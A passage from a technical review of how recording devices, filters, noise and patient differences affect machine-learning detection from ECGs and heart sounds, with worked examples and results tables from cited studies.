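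Low-pass filters remove high-frequency noise but also blunt the edges of the QRS complex. *Reliable Detection of Myocardial Ischemia Using Machine Learning* notes that a 40 Hz cutoff removes this noise well but raises the J point, while a 150 Hz cutoff avoids raising the J point but leaves more noise.

Staff can change a monitor's filter settings at the bedside. *The influence of electrocardiogram (ECG) filters* lists the filters on operating-theatre monitors from five makers. One General Electric monitor has four filter bands, the widest from 0.05 to 100 Hz and the narrowest from 5 to 25 Hz. The narrowest removes nearly all the information about ST level, so a network that relies on the ST segment could fail even on recordings from a monitor that was used to collect its training data.

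### Stethoscopes, phones and built-in processing

Stethoscopes differ most obviously in their frequency response, or how strongly they pass each frequency. *StethAid*, which describes a digital stethoscope for children, compares the device's response with those of three commercial models. The device's response is flat up to 500 Hz, slightly weaker up to 1,000 Hz, and 60 dB down above that, a thousandth of the amplitude. It is closer to the responses of the Littmann 3200 and Thinklabs One below 150 Hz, but follows the Eko Core's from 100 to 1,000 Hz. This suggests that the commercial models differ from one another within the frequency range of murmurs.

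A manufacturer's stated frequency range is a poor guide to how recording devices differ. *Audiological Diagnosis of Valvular and Congenital Heart Diseases* lists 20 to 2,000 Hz for both the Thinklabs One and the Littmann 3200 in diaphragm mode, but the StethAid comparison shows a sharp drop above 1,000 Hz for every device.

A single stethoscope can also produce quite different recordings depending on its mode. The stethoscope in *Manikin-Recorded Cardiopulmonary Sounds Dataset Using Digital Stethoscope* (2024) covers 20 to 200 Hz in bell mode, 50 to 500 Hz in midrange mode and 100 to 500 Hz in diaphragm mode. Diaphragm mode therefore weakens the 25–45 Hz band where S1 is strongest, and bell mode weakens the upper half of the murmur range.

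Contact with the body also affects the recording. *Sound differences between electronic and acoustic stethoscopes* compared heart sounds recorded through an acoustic stethoscope and several electronic ones, and found clearly different spectra for every device and mode. The experiment used body sounds because a test signal played through a loudspeaker would miss the effect of the mechanical coupling between chestpiece and body. Pressing harder tightens the skin under the chestpiece and usually weakens low frequencies, so two nurses using the same stethoscope can record different spectra.

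*A Visual Domain Transfer Learning Approach for Heartbeat Sound Classification* (2021) describes a public competition that combined recordings from two devices: an iPhone pressed against bare skin, which took 44,100 samples a second, and a digital stethoscope, which took 4,000. The phone's higher rate captures extra frequencies that contain mainly noise.

Some devices also process the sound before saving it. Automatic gain control turns up quiet passages, which makes a faint murmur louder relative to S1. Noise cancellation can remove parts of the heart sound that resemble noise, and lossy file compression discards detail that people are unlikely to hear. The effects of these steps depend on the sound, so a fixed frequency response cannot describe them.

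### What a device does to a spectrogram

For a device whose behaviour stays fixed, the effect on a spectrogram is easy to derive. Azam, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Heart Sound Classification Considering Additive Noise and Convolutional Distortion*, use a version of the earlier recording equation in which the background noise n passes through the stethoscope along with the heart sound s:

x = h ∗ (s + n)

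The spectrum is then X(f) = H(f)[S(f) + N(f)]. A spectrogram contains the power in each short window t. If the heart sound and the noise are unrelated, the terms that mix them average out to about zero within each frequency band, which leaves

|X(f, t)|² ≈ |H(f)|² (|S(f, t)|² + |N(f, t)|²)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log |X(f, t)|² ≈ log |H(f)|² + log(|S(f, t)|² + |N(f, t)|²)

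The first term on the right does not depend on time, so the stethoscope adds a fixed offset to each frequency row even when there is background noise. Subtracting each row's average over time removes that offset. Speech engineers developed this technique to cope with different microphones.

Suppose stethoscope A has a flat response. Stethoscope B doubles every amplitude, which adds 6 dB, but also cuts the amplitude at 300 Hz to a tenth, which subtracts 20 dB there. The invented decibel values below describe one heart during S1, a murmur and a quiet interval.

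| Recording | 60 Hz row: S1, murmur, quiet | 300 Hz row: S1, murmur, quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 20, 15 | 10, 16, 1 |
| B | 46, 26, 21 | −4, 2, −13 |
| A, minus the mean of all six values | 23, 3, −2 | −7, −1, −16 |
| B, minus the mean of all six values | 33, 13, 8 | −17, −11, −26 |
| A, minus each row's mean | 15, −5, −10 | 1, 7, −8 |
| B, minus each row's mean | 15, −5, −10 | 1, 7, −8 |
| B with electronic noise at 0 dB, minus each row's mean | 15, −5, −10 | −0.5, 2.2, −1.7 |

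Subtracting a single mean from each recording removes the difference in gain, but the two recordings still differ by 10 dB at 60 Hz and by 10 dB in the opposite direction at 300 Hz. Subtracting the mean at each frequency makes them identical. The last row of the table adds noise from B's electronics, which enters after the sensor has weakened the murmur. With this noise, the difference between the murmur and the quiet interval at 300 Hz falls from 15 dB to 3.9 dB, and no subtraction can restore it.

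### What standardisation can and cannot remove

Many pipelines standardise the waveform instead of the spectrogram. Kutlu and Çolak rescaled each recording to zero mean and unit standard deviation, which removes overall gain and any constant voltage offset but leaves the frequency response unchanged.

In *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation*, Bao, Bi and colleagues (2026) divided each four-second clip by its largest value. This removes differences in gain, but a single loud click can then set the scale for the whole clip. They then standardised the log-spectrograms with a single mean and standard deviation, estimated from 256 training clips and applied unchanged to all other data. These constants would not remove any of the offset that a new stethoscope adds to the log-spectrograms.

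Subtracting row means also removes anything steady in the heart sound, so a murmur that continues through the whole beat would lose much of its distinctive spectrum. The means also depend on what the recording contains, so a fast heartbeat, with more S1 sounds per second, shifts them even when the device is the same.

Standardisation cannot restore a frequency band that the device has removed. Clipping, in which a signal exceeds the converter's range and its peaks become flat, also destroys information and adds frequencies that were not in the original sound. Bao and colleagues discarded any audio clip in which more than 1% of samples lay above 99% of the maximum, and did not try to repair the clipping.

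Humayun and colleagues found that features of the heart sound recordings in the PhysioNet/CinC 2016 dataset varied more with the sensor than with the condition of the heart, which could make the device a misleading cue to diagnosis. When they grouped the recordings automatically, the normal ones from Dalian formed two clusters, most likely because researchers there had used two kinds of stethoscope.

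### The same patients on two ECG devices

In paired recordings, simple timing measurements are fairly consistent on average between ECG devices. *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion* (2026) compared a smartwatch with a chest ECG recorded at the same time. The average difference in QRS duration ranged from 0.56 to 1.55 milliseconds across five measurement periods, which is small compared with a typical duration of 80 to 100 milliseconds.

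Two devices can differ little on average but widely on individual recordings. *Multi-Tier Validation of a Single-Lead Wearable ECG Signal-Processing Pipeline* cites a comparison of the Apple Watch with a 12-lead ECG in 43 healthy volunteers. The watch's QRS durations were 6.89 milliseconds shorter on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 14.81 milliseconds. If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them would lie between 36 milliseconds shorter and 22 milliseconds longer. Part of that spread comes from how the software or person marked the start and end of the QRS complex, rather than from the hardware.

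Networks may also use details that interval measurements do not capture. In *Mismatch between lead I from the 12-Lead ECG and smartwatch ECG*, Jang and Lee (2025) trained a network on lead I from about 151,000 hospital ECGs to detect a weakly pumping left ventricle. They tested it on 2,441 smartwatch recordings, each made within 24 hours of a hospital ECG, and tracked its performance throughout training.

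Performance on the hospital training and test data rose together, with a correlation of at least 0.89. Watch performance tracked hospital performance much less closely, with correlations of 0.54 for the Apple Watch and 0.69 for the Galaxy Watch. A developer who used hospital data to decide when to stop training could therefore choose a version of the network that performs poorly on the watch. These correlations do not measure how much accuracy the network lost, and scores on the smaller watch test sets would fluctuate more by chance.

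Other networks trained on hospital lead I signals have performed well on real devices. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026), a review of portable ECG devices, describes a network trained on lead I signals derived from more than three million hospital ECGs. On 24,808 recordings from a handheld AliveCor device, it had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for extra beats and for delayed or blocked conduction between the upper and lower chambers of the heart.

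### From twelve leads to one

Most experiments on reduced leads delete leads from a hospital ECG instead of recording with a portable device, so the signal still reflects gel electrodes, hospital filters and a patient lying still. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) acknowledges that hospital lead I is only a proxy for wearable signals, because it lacks their movement artefacts.

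Researchers can delete leads to measure how much diagnostic information the remaining ones carry. *Convolutional neural network (CNN)-enabled electrocardiogram (ECG) analysis* describes small networks trained on PTB-XL to detect 20 abnormalities. A network built for lead I alone had an AUROC 8.7% lower on average than one built for all twelve leads, and adding a second lead reduced the gap to 2.8%.

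Performance can fall much further when a network has not been prepared for fewer leads. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) adapted seven published foundation models and their own, RELAY, to each task using 12-lead recordings, then tested them with fewer leads without retraining.

RELAY represents an ECG as a graph, a set of points with connections between them. It works in four steps:

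1. Cut each available lead of a five-second recording into 20 overlapping pieces of about 0.4 seconds, and make each piece a point.
2. Connect all pieces from the same lead, and connect pieces from different leads that cover the same moment.
3. Let connected points exchange information through two layers of the network.
4. Average all the points and use the result to predict the diagnosis.

A missing lead makes the graph smaller. Six of the other models require a full set of leads, so the researchers filled the missing ones with zeros, the same signal a detached electrode would produce. The seventh, ST-MEM, accepts any number of leads but requires each one to be identified.

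Coppola and colleagues pretrained RELAY on 9.2 million 12-lead ECGs from five countries without using diagnoses. For each ECG, they kept one to twelve randomly chosen leads and hid 40% of the pieces in each lead. The network learned to predict which group of similar waveforms each hidden piece belonged to.

The table gives macro AUROC, the average AUROC across labels, as a percentage. The first three columns are averages over 24 classification benchmarks on hospital ECGs, and the last two are results from real devices.

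| Model | 12 leads | Lead I only | One random lead | Handheld device | Adhesive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 89.0 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 80.6 | 63.2 |
| ECG-JEPA | 89.2 | 74.7 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 70.4 |
| ST-MEM | 87.6 | 52.7 | 63.7 | 49.9 | 67.1 |
| MERL | 88.3 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 48.1 |
| ECGFM-KED | 86.0 | 54.7 | 53.5 | 41.3 | 49.3 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 87.4 | 57.2 | 55.4 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
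| ECG-CPC | 89.7 | 56.0 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 56.6 |
| RELAY | 88.0 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 81.5 |

All eight models scored within four points of one another with twelve leads. With lead I alone, their scores fell by between 12.1 points (RELAY) and 34.9 points (ST-MEM). ECG-CPC, the best model with twelve leads, fell 33.7 points to near chance.

Other models did far better with the same lead, so missing information cannot explain losses that large. Part of the problem is how a model represents missing leads. In a separate experiment on six rhythm and conduction diagnoses, a version of RELAY scored 96.6 with twelve leads and 87.4 with lead I alone. Filling the missing leads with zeros instead of omitting them lowered the lead I score to 82.5. The published models also differ from RELAY in size, training data and design, so the experiment does not show how much of their losses came from zero-filling.

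The patch's electrodes record a lead that matches none of the standard twelve, so the researchers had to choose which standard lead to label it as. ST-MEM's AUROC on the same recordings ranged from 50.0 to 82.0 depending on that choice. RELAY does not use lead names, so its AUROC stayed at 81.5.

Cut-offs also transferred badly. Coppola and colleagues chose cut-offs that gave 90% specificity for atrial fibrillation on 12-lead hospital ECGs, then applied them to the handheld recordings. Four of the published models flagged almost every recording, and the other three detected at most 11% of the atrial fibrillation. RELAY detected 98.7%, but its specificity fell to 41.4%. Choosing the cut-off using only lead I of the hospital ECGs raised ECG-JEPA's balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 79.9%, above RELAY's 73.7%. Much of ECG-JEPA's failure therefore came from a misplaced cut-off, which its developers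 could have corrected without recordings from the handheld device.

RELAY scored higher on the real handheld device than on simulated lead I, probably because the handheld test covered only atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm, while the simulated benchmarks included many harder targets. Because the tests differed in both targets and patients, the gap between their scores does not isolate the effect of the hardware. El-Medany and colleagues add that a successful result on a real device may not hold after a firmware update or on the next generation of hardware.

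## Noise in the recordings

The same stethoscope used on the same patient produces different recordings in a quiet office and a crowded screening hall because the noise differs. Noise does the most damage where it overlaps the heart signal in frequency, because a filter that removes the noise there also removes part of the signal.

| Signal | Disturbance | Source | Approximate frequencies | What it can hide or imitate |
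|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | Baseline wander | Breathing, body movement | Mostly below 0.5 Hz | Level of the ST segment |
| ECG | Tremor | Shaking limbs | 3–12 Hz | P and T waves |
| ECG | Muscle activity | Tense muscles near the electrodes | 12–50 Hz and 100–150 Hz | P waves, edges of the QRS complex |
| ECG | Mains hum | Nearby wiring | 50 or 60 Hz and multiples | Small notches in the QRS complex |
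| ECG | Electrode motion | Changing contact with the skin | Broad | An extra heartbeat |
| PCG | Breathing | Air moving through the lungs | 100–1,000 Hz | Soft murmurs |
| PCG | Speech, crying | People in the room | 100 Hz to several kHz | Murmurs |
| PCG | Friction | Chestpiece sliding on skin or clothes | Broad | Clicks and murmurs |
| PCG | Lost contact | Chestpiece lifting off the skin | None of its own | Every heart sound |

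*Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography* (Khunte, Sangha and colleagues, 2023) gives the frequency bands for tremor and muscle activity. Mains hum is the easiest noise to remove because it occupies a few narrow bands. Electrode motion is much harder to remove because it can produce bursts with the size and duration of a real QRS complex. Lost electrode contact removes the heart signal rather than adding noise, so no filter can restore it.

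### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the heart signal with the power of the noise, where power is the average squared amplitude. Researchers usually express it in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise)

Suppose the root-mean-square amplitude is 0.20 mV for an ECG and 0.063 mV for the muscle noise in it. The amplitude ratio is about 3.2, the power ratio is about 10, and the SNR is 10 dB. At 20 dB the noise would be 0.020 mV, and at 0 dB it would be as strong as the ECG. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) cites 10 dB as an average level for muscle noise in ECGs recorded during people's daily activities.

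The SNR of a whole recording can seem adequate even when noise hides the part needed for diagnosis. If a murmur has a tenth of the recording's overall amplitude, its power is 20 dB lower, so in a recording with an SNR of 10 dB the murmur is 10 dB weaker than the noise. Similarly, in the ECGs in *DeepArrhythmia*, white noise at 6 dB obscured the P and T waves but left the QRS complexes identifiable. A detector could still work at that level if it needed only the heart rate, but not if it needed the P wave.

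### Noise in training and noise in use

A network can memorise the noise in its training recordings. Suppose 10,000 yes-or-no features describe the noise in each recording, such as whether someone coughs in the first second, and each is a coin toss unrelated to disease. With ten training recordings, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the diagnoses exactly, so about ten of them will. With 100 recordings, it is practically impossible for any single feature to match, but even a small network can fit much larger sets by combining many features. Fitting noise this way raises training accuracy but doesn't help the network diagnose new patients.

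Marocchi, Fynn and Rong (2026), in *Noise-Robust Contrastive Learning with an MFCC-Conformer For Coronary Artery Disease Detection*, discarded heart sound segments with sudden loud noise before training. Accuracy across 297 people was 78.4%, 4.1 percentage points higher than without this step. Memorisation of noise may explain the gain, but noise also hides heart sounds, and if the test audio was filtered too, the test would have been easier.

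A network can also fail when recordings made in use contain a kind of noise that was absent from its training recordings. When noise n is added to the heart signal s, a first-layer filter with weights w outputs w·s + w·n. Training makes w·s informative but, without examples of this noise, does not push w·n towards zero, so the later layers receive values unlike any they were trained on.

*TRACE* (2026) trained networks on PTB-XL recordings after a 0.5 Hz high-pass filter had removed slow drift. It then added a 0.2 Hz wave to the filtered test recordings to simulate a clinic skipping the filter. The wave lowered a plain convolutional network's macro F1, the average F1 across diagnoses, from 71.9 to 27.6, while white noise lowered it by only 0.1.

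The drift was stronger than the white noise, leaving an SNR of about 3 dB, by the definition above, compared with about 14 dB. The cut-offs also came from clean recordings, so new cut-offs might have recovered part of the loss. Even so, the result depended heavily on the network. Under the same drift, ECGFounder, pretrained on more than ten million ECGs, fell only from 71.2 to 66.5, while HeartLang, pretrained on about 800,000, fell from 68.8 to 21.8.

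### Two murmur detectors under four kinds of noise

The most detailed recent test on heart sounds is in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, by Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026). They rebuilt two murmur detectors from the 2022 PhysioNet competition and tested them on the 942 public CirCor patients, divided into five groups. One, HMS-Net, is a convolutional network that analyses spectrograms at several scales. The other, BiLSTM, is a recurrent network that processes a recording step by step, both forwards and backwards in time.

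Of the 942 patients, 179 have the murmur label "present", 68 "unknown" and 695 "absent". The competition's weighted accuracy counts a correct "present" five times, a correct "unknown" three times and a correct "absent" once:

weighted accuracy = (5 × correct present + 3 × correct unknown + correct absent) / (5 × 179 + 3 × 68 + 695)

On the original recordings, HMS-Net had a weighted accuracy of 80.2% and BiLSTM had 74.6%, both close to the published results. For comparison, always predicting that a murmur is absent gives a weighted accuracy of 38.7% and a plain accuracy of 73.8%, while always predicting that one is present gives 49.9% and 19.0%, respectively.

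The researchers added four kinds of noise to the test recordings:

- white noise, with equal power at every frequency
- pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies
- uniform noise, whose values are equally likely anywhere within a fixed range
- salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered samples into spikes

They used the first three kinds of noise at 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB, and put spikes of three times the local standard deviation in 1, 3, 5 or 10% of samples. In an earlier version with full-scale spikes, accuracy collapsed even at 1%, so the apparent robustness depends partly on the spike size the experimenter chooses.

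The researchers added noise before each system preprocessed the signals. Preprocessing then raised the SNR by 5 to 12 dB for BiLSTM and lowered it by 4 to 9 dB for HMS-Net. At a nominal 10 dB, BiLSTM therefore received signals at 15 to 22 dB and HMS-Net at 1 to 6 dB.

Filtering a heart sound recording can lower its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) if the filter removes too much of the heart sound along with the noise. In a recording with 4,000 samples a second, white noise is spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 Hz, so a filter that keeps 25 to 400 Hz passes about 19% of the noise power. If the filter keeps nearly all of the heart sound, the SNR rises by about 7 dB. If it removes 90% of the heart sound's power, the SNR falls by about 3 dB.

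With the same voting rule for both systems, BiLSTM had higher plain and weighted accuracy than HMS-Net in all 16 noise conditions. Under white noise at 0 dB, its plain accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 21.2% for HMS-Net. Ladislaus and colleagues conclude only that the whole BiLSTM system is more robust, because the experiment cannot separate the effect of the network from that of its preprocessing. HMS-Net's 21.2% is close to the score for always predicting that a murmur is present, which suggests that it classified noise as murmurs, although Ladislaus and colleagues do not report the distribution of its predictions.

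**The rule for combining window labels hid failures.** Each network labels short windows, and a rule combines these labels into one answer per patient. HMS-Net's rule generally labels a recording "present" if its "present" windows add up to at least three seconds, and labels the patient "present" if any recording is. A majority vote instead takes the most common answer. For a patient with a murmur and four 15-second recordings, HMS-Net's rule could still give the right answer even if noise masked the murmur in 57 of the 60 seconds.

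On the original recordings, HMS-Net's own rule gave a weighted accuracy 2.9 points higher than majority voting. With spikes in 1, 5 and 10% of samples, the gap was 7.3, 16.8 and 13.4 points. Ladislaus and colleagues attribute the wider gap to disagreement between windows, which HMS-Net's rule tolerates. Part of it may come from false alarms. If noise produces scattered "present" windows across the recordings, the rule labels more patients "present", and weighted accuracy gives five times the credit for correct "present" labels.

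**Training on noise improved some measures.** Ladislaus and colleagues then trained both networks further on recordings with white, pink or uniform noise at random levels. They held out salt-and-pepper noise to test whether the benefit extended to an unfamiliar kind. One version used 0 to 20 dB for all three training noises, and another narrowed the range to 0 to 10 dB for white and uniform noise.

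With majority voting, BiLSTM's weighted accuracy rose by 1.9 to 3.9 points in all eight combinations of training version and test noise. With its own rule, which relies on the recording with the highest murmur score, it fell by 1.3 to 3.7 points in all eight, though none of the falls was significant alone. The researchers infer that training moved borderline votes without improving individual predictions. This is plausible, but they could not check it directly because CirCor has no labels for individual windows.

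After HMS-Net was trained on the narrower range, its plain accuracy with 1% spikes fell by 8.3 points (p < 0.001), but its weighted accuracy fell by only 0.7 points (p = 0.37). The network correctly cleared 63.0% of patients without murmurs, down from 76.5%, and detected 83.4% of those with murmurs, up from 73.7%. It therefore misclassified about 94 more patients without murmurs and found 17 more murmurs, a net loss of 77 correct classifications. Weighted accuracy gives patients with murmurs five times the weight, so the 17 additional detections almost offset the 94 additional errors. Whether the training helped depends on how a screening programme weighs a missed murmur against an unnecessary referral.

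### Noise stress tests on ECG

Most ECG tests add noise from the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, which dates from the 1980s. It holds three half-hour recordings, of baseline wander, muscle activity and electrode motion, made with electrodes placed on the limbs so that the heartbeat was not visible. A researcher picks an excerpt n, scales it and adds it to a clean ECG s:

x = s + a·n, where a = √[P_signal / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10))]

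Current systems often do well in noise tests. *DeepArrhythmia* lost almost no accuracy to baseline wander, or to white noise down to 12 dB. At 6 dB, white noise mainly affected beats that the system must recognise by their shape. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* reports accuracy above 99% at 12 and 18 dB. But its training recordings contained noise from the same procedure, so only the strength of the noise was new in the test.

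*Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological ECG noise* (Venton, Harris and colleagues, 2021) compared training with and without noise, using 2,678 ECGs with normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or a lowered ST segment. A network trained on clean time-frequency images had an F1 of 0.79 on clean ECGs and 0.65 on ECGs with all three MIT-BIH noises at 5 to 10 dB. A network trained with that noise scored 0.77 on the noisy ECGs. The noisy ECGs evidently still contained most of the diagnostic information, so most of the clean-trained network's drop in F1 came from its unfamiliarity with the noise.

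Khunte and colleagues found the same pattern with 385,601 lead I recordings and a harder task, detecting a weakly pumping left ventricle. They trained one network on the original recordings and another on recordings with random noise added in four frequency bands. Both had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean ECGs. When noise from a portable device was twice as strong as the signal, the AUROC fell to 0.72 for the ordinary network and 0.87 for the noise-trained one. At a cut-off chosen on clean ECGs, the ordinary network's specificity fell from 69% to 13%, so it wrongly flagged 87% of people without the condition. The portable noise all came from one 30-second recording, so these results are limited evidence of how the network would perform on the device itself.

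### What discarding noisy recordings does to a benchmark

Many researchers remove poor recordings before testing. *A Robust and Efficient Workflow for Heart Valve Disease Detection* (Lai, Chang and colleagues, 2025) dropped 279 recordings marked "unsure" from PhysioNet/CinC 2016, or 8.6% of the total. Its network then scored 90.7% when tested within that collection. The same design scored 99.6% within the Yaseen set, whose creators had already excluded noisy files.

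Lai and colleagues measured recording quality by dividing the energy between 20 and 700 Hz by the energy outside that band. This ratio averaged 707 for the Yaseen dataset, 28 for the PhysioNet/CinC recordings they kept and 2 for those they dropped. It averaged 19.7 for misclassified recordings and 27.9 for the others, but this comparison appears to be based on only 22 errors. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of quality because speech within the band raises it. One "unsure" recording had a ratio of 66 but no clear heartbeat.

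Removing poor-quality recordings from a test set raises a network's score but leaves its performance on those recordings unknown. Jabbar, Grooby and colleagues (2025) included them in a separate test in *Congenital Heart Disease Classification Using Phonocardiograms*. Their network was 94.1% accurate on the main test set of recordings from Bangladesh and about 80% accurate on recordings that cardiologists had judged too poor for diagnosis.

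Quality filters can also remove disease. Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, describe a network from 2022 that sorts ECGs into clean and noisy. They ran it on a Chinese hospital collection that they describe as clean:

| Rhythm | ECGs | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Slow normal rhythm (sinus bradycardia) | 3,889 | 92.7% |
| Normal rhythm | 1,826 | 91.0% |
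| Atrial fibrillation | 1,780 | 65.8% |
| Atrial flutter | 445 | 62.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 587 | 58.8% |

In a benchmark of the normal and atrial fibrillation recordings, filtering would reduce the share of fibrillation recordings from 49% to 41%. The remaining recordings would probably also be more typical. The filter rejected unusual beats, possibly because it was trained on ECGs that software had labelled partly by matching beats to a template.

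Noise filters can work on new data. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (Kalpande, Sahu and Lone, 2025) reports an average noise detection accuracy above 90% across four datasets. But the method uses variation between heartbeats, which atrial fibrillation also changes, so the overall accuracy does not rule out the problem Mao and colleagues described. A benchmark should give the rejection rate for each diagnosis.

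An evaluation of a model should also count the people whose recordings are too poor to give a result. Khunte and colleagues cite a smartwatch screening study for atrial fibrillation that excluded 22% of patients because of poor signals. Whether a recording is usable also depends on the task. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025) describes a quality scale whose middle grade means that only the QRS complexes are reliable. A recording with that grade can be used to measure heart rate, but not to assess the ST segment reliably.

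### Why added noise may not predict behaviour in a clinic

Researchers add noise to clean recordings because measuring how well a method restores an ECG requires a clean version for comparison, which recordings from daily life rarely have (*TrustFlow-ECG*, 2026). The noisy copy also keeps the original diagnosis, and researchers can vary one disturbance at a time.

The MIT-BIH electrode motion recording also contains baseline wander and muscle noise, so the noise types are not fully separated. Each half-hour file yields only 180 non-overlapping ten-second excerpts, so a network trained and tested on the same file may learn that file's particular noise. In tests on CirCor, the recordings used as clean signals already contain noise from the original screening campaigns. The SNR calculation treats that noise as part of the heart signal, so the true SNR at a nominal 20 dB is lower.

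Adding noise also leaves the underlying heart signal intact, while real disturbances often alter it. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (2026) cites evidence that poor contact between skin and electrode reduces the amplitude of the ECG itself. Unlike random noise, real noise can also be linked to the patient's condition. Movement can change both the heart rate and the noise, and an illness that leaves a patient breathless also makes their breathing sounds louder.

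In *Instant Preliminary Cardiac Analysis from Smartphone Auscultation*, Jose, Decorte and Locquet (2026) adapted a murmur detector for a commercial system for dogs. The detector had an F1 of 0.89 on the human PhysioNet collections before they adapted it. Vets and nurses recorded the dogs by holding phones against the dogs' chests. The system estimated heart rate with an average error of 8.4% across 38 recordings, but the team considered sound quality too variable to fully evaluate murmur detection.

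## Differences between patients, prevalence and diagnostic labels

A resting heart rate of 45 is ordinary in a professional footballer but can be a sign of failing conduction in a 75-year-old. Their ECGs may look alike, and a network that receives only the trace will then give them similar scores. One of those scores will be misleading, even if the recording is clean and comes from a device used in training. Age, build, fitness and other illnesses change the waveform, and the mix of patients differs in these respects from one dataset to the next.

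### The same waveform in different people

Children's hearts beat faster than adults'. Oliveira and colleagues report a mean heart rate of 102 beats a minute in the CirCor dataset, where the mean age is about six. A resting adult with that rate would have tachycardia. Inverted T waves over the right side of the chest are normal in young children but can indicate disease of the right ventricle in adults. Many healthy children have innocent murmurs, which are harmless sounds of blood flow, whereas a new murmur in an older adult more often comes from a stiff or narrowed valve.

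Body build mainly changes amplitude, because fat and air-filled lung between the heart and the sensor weaken both signals. A thin teenager can have QRS complexes tall enough to meet the voltage criteria for thickened heart muscle. The same criteria can miss real thickening in a heavy patient.

A second illness can distort the pattern that a network uses to detect the first. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews a detector of weak heart pumping that did worse in patients with atrial fibrillation, a fast heart rate or wide QRS complexes. A detector of cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle, did worse in patients with a thickened left ventricle or a conduction block on the left side.

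A louder murmur doesn't always mean a more severe defect either. Oliveira and colleagues note that a small hole between the heart's lower chambers makes a louder, harsher murmur than a large one, although the large hole causes more symptoms. A murmur can therefore get louder as the hole closes and the child improves.

In *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds*, Waaler, Melbye and colleagues (2024) trained a network to grade murmurs in a general population sample of 2,124 Norwegians aged 40 or over, then compared its grades with heart ultrasound (echocardiography). The network detected aortic stenosis with an AUROC of 0.979, or 0.993 for cases that were at least moderate. For at least moderate regurgitation (leakage), the AUROC was only 0.634 at the aortic valve and 0.549 at the mitral valve, but it was 0.756 and 0.711 for cases with breathlessness. Hospital datasets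 probably contain more of these symptomatic cases, so a network can perform better on hospital patients than it will in a screening programme.

A network may detect one disease from the signs of another. The annotators heard the characteristic murmur of mitral stenosis in none of the 13 participants who had the disease, but the network detected ten of the cases. Six of those ten participants also had aortic stenosis, whose murmur may explain the detections. If so, the network might do worse in places where rheumatic fever causes mitral stenosis in younger people with healthy aortic valves.

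### Three ECG models tested on 43 footballers

Athletes are a hard test for ECG models because training slows the resting heart and enlarges its chambers, so a healthy athlete's ECG can meet the criteria for a diagnosis. Goelz, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening*, tested three foundation models on 43 male professional footballers with a mean age of 20. ECGFounder was trained on 10.8 million ECGs labelled with diagnoses. HuBERT-ECG and ECG-FM were trained without diagnoses, on about 9.1 million and 700,000 ECGs respectively.

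The researchers fine-tuned all three on 87,662 ECGs from the PhysioNet/CinC 2021 collection, whose patients had a mean age of 59. They used 80% of the ECGs for training, 10% to decide when to stop training and 10% as a clinical test set. One sports cardiologist labelled the footballers' ECGs using the collection's list of diagnoses. The cut-off was 0.5 throughout.

| Model | AUROC, clinical | AUROC, footballers (95% interval) | Sensitivity, clinical | Sensitivity, footballers (95% interval) |
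|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 0.97 | 0.80 (0.71–0.88) | 0.89 | 0.36 (0.14–0.59) |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.94 | 0.73 (0.61–0.84) | 0.81 | 0.46 (0.23–0.71) |
| ECGFounder | 0.97 | 0.84 (0.74–0.92) | 0.86 | 0.57 (0.33–0.81) |

The AUROC figures are averages over ten diagnoses, and the sensitivity figures are averages over eleven. On 20,000 Brazilian ECGs, the same models had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 for six diagnoses, so moving to recordings from another country did not by itself cause a comparable loss.

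The intervals come from resampling the diagnoses, some of which occur in the same people, but resampling the footballers instead led to the same main conclusions. The ranking of the models by sensitivity is not robust, because it depends heavily on three diagnoses that occurred in only one or two footballers each. These diagnoses counted as much as the others, although they involved at most four people in total. Without them, the average sensitivities would be 0.49 for ECG-FM, 0.52 for HuBERT-ECG and 0.54 for ECGFounder, and most of the apparent difference between the models would disappear.

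Results for the commoner labels varied widely. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Label | Footballers with it | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus arrhythmia | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Sinus bradycardia | 18 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Incomplete right bundle branch block | 19 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Complete right bundle branch block | 20 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Normal sinus rhythm | 43 | 0.40–0.51 | not defined |
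| Bundle branch block | 18 | 0.00 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Bradycardia | 17 | 0.00 | 0.47–0.81 |

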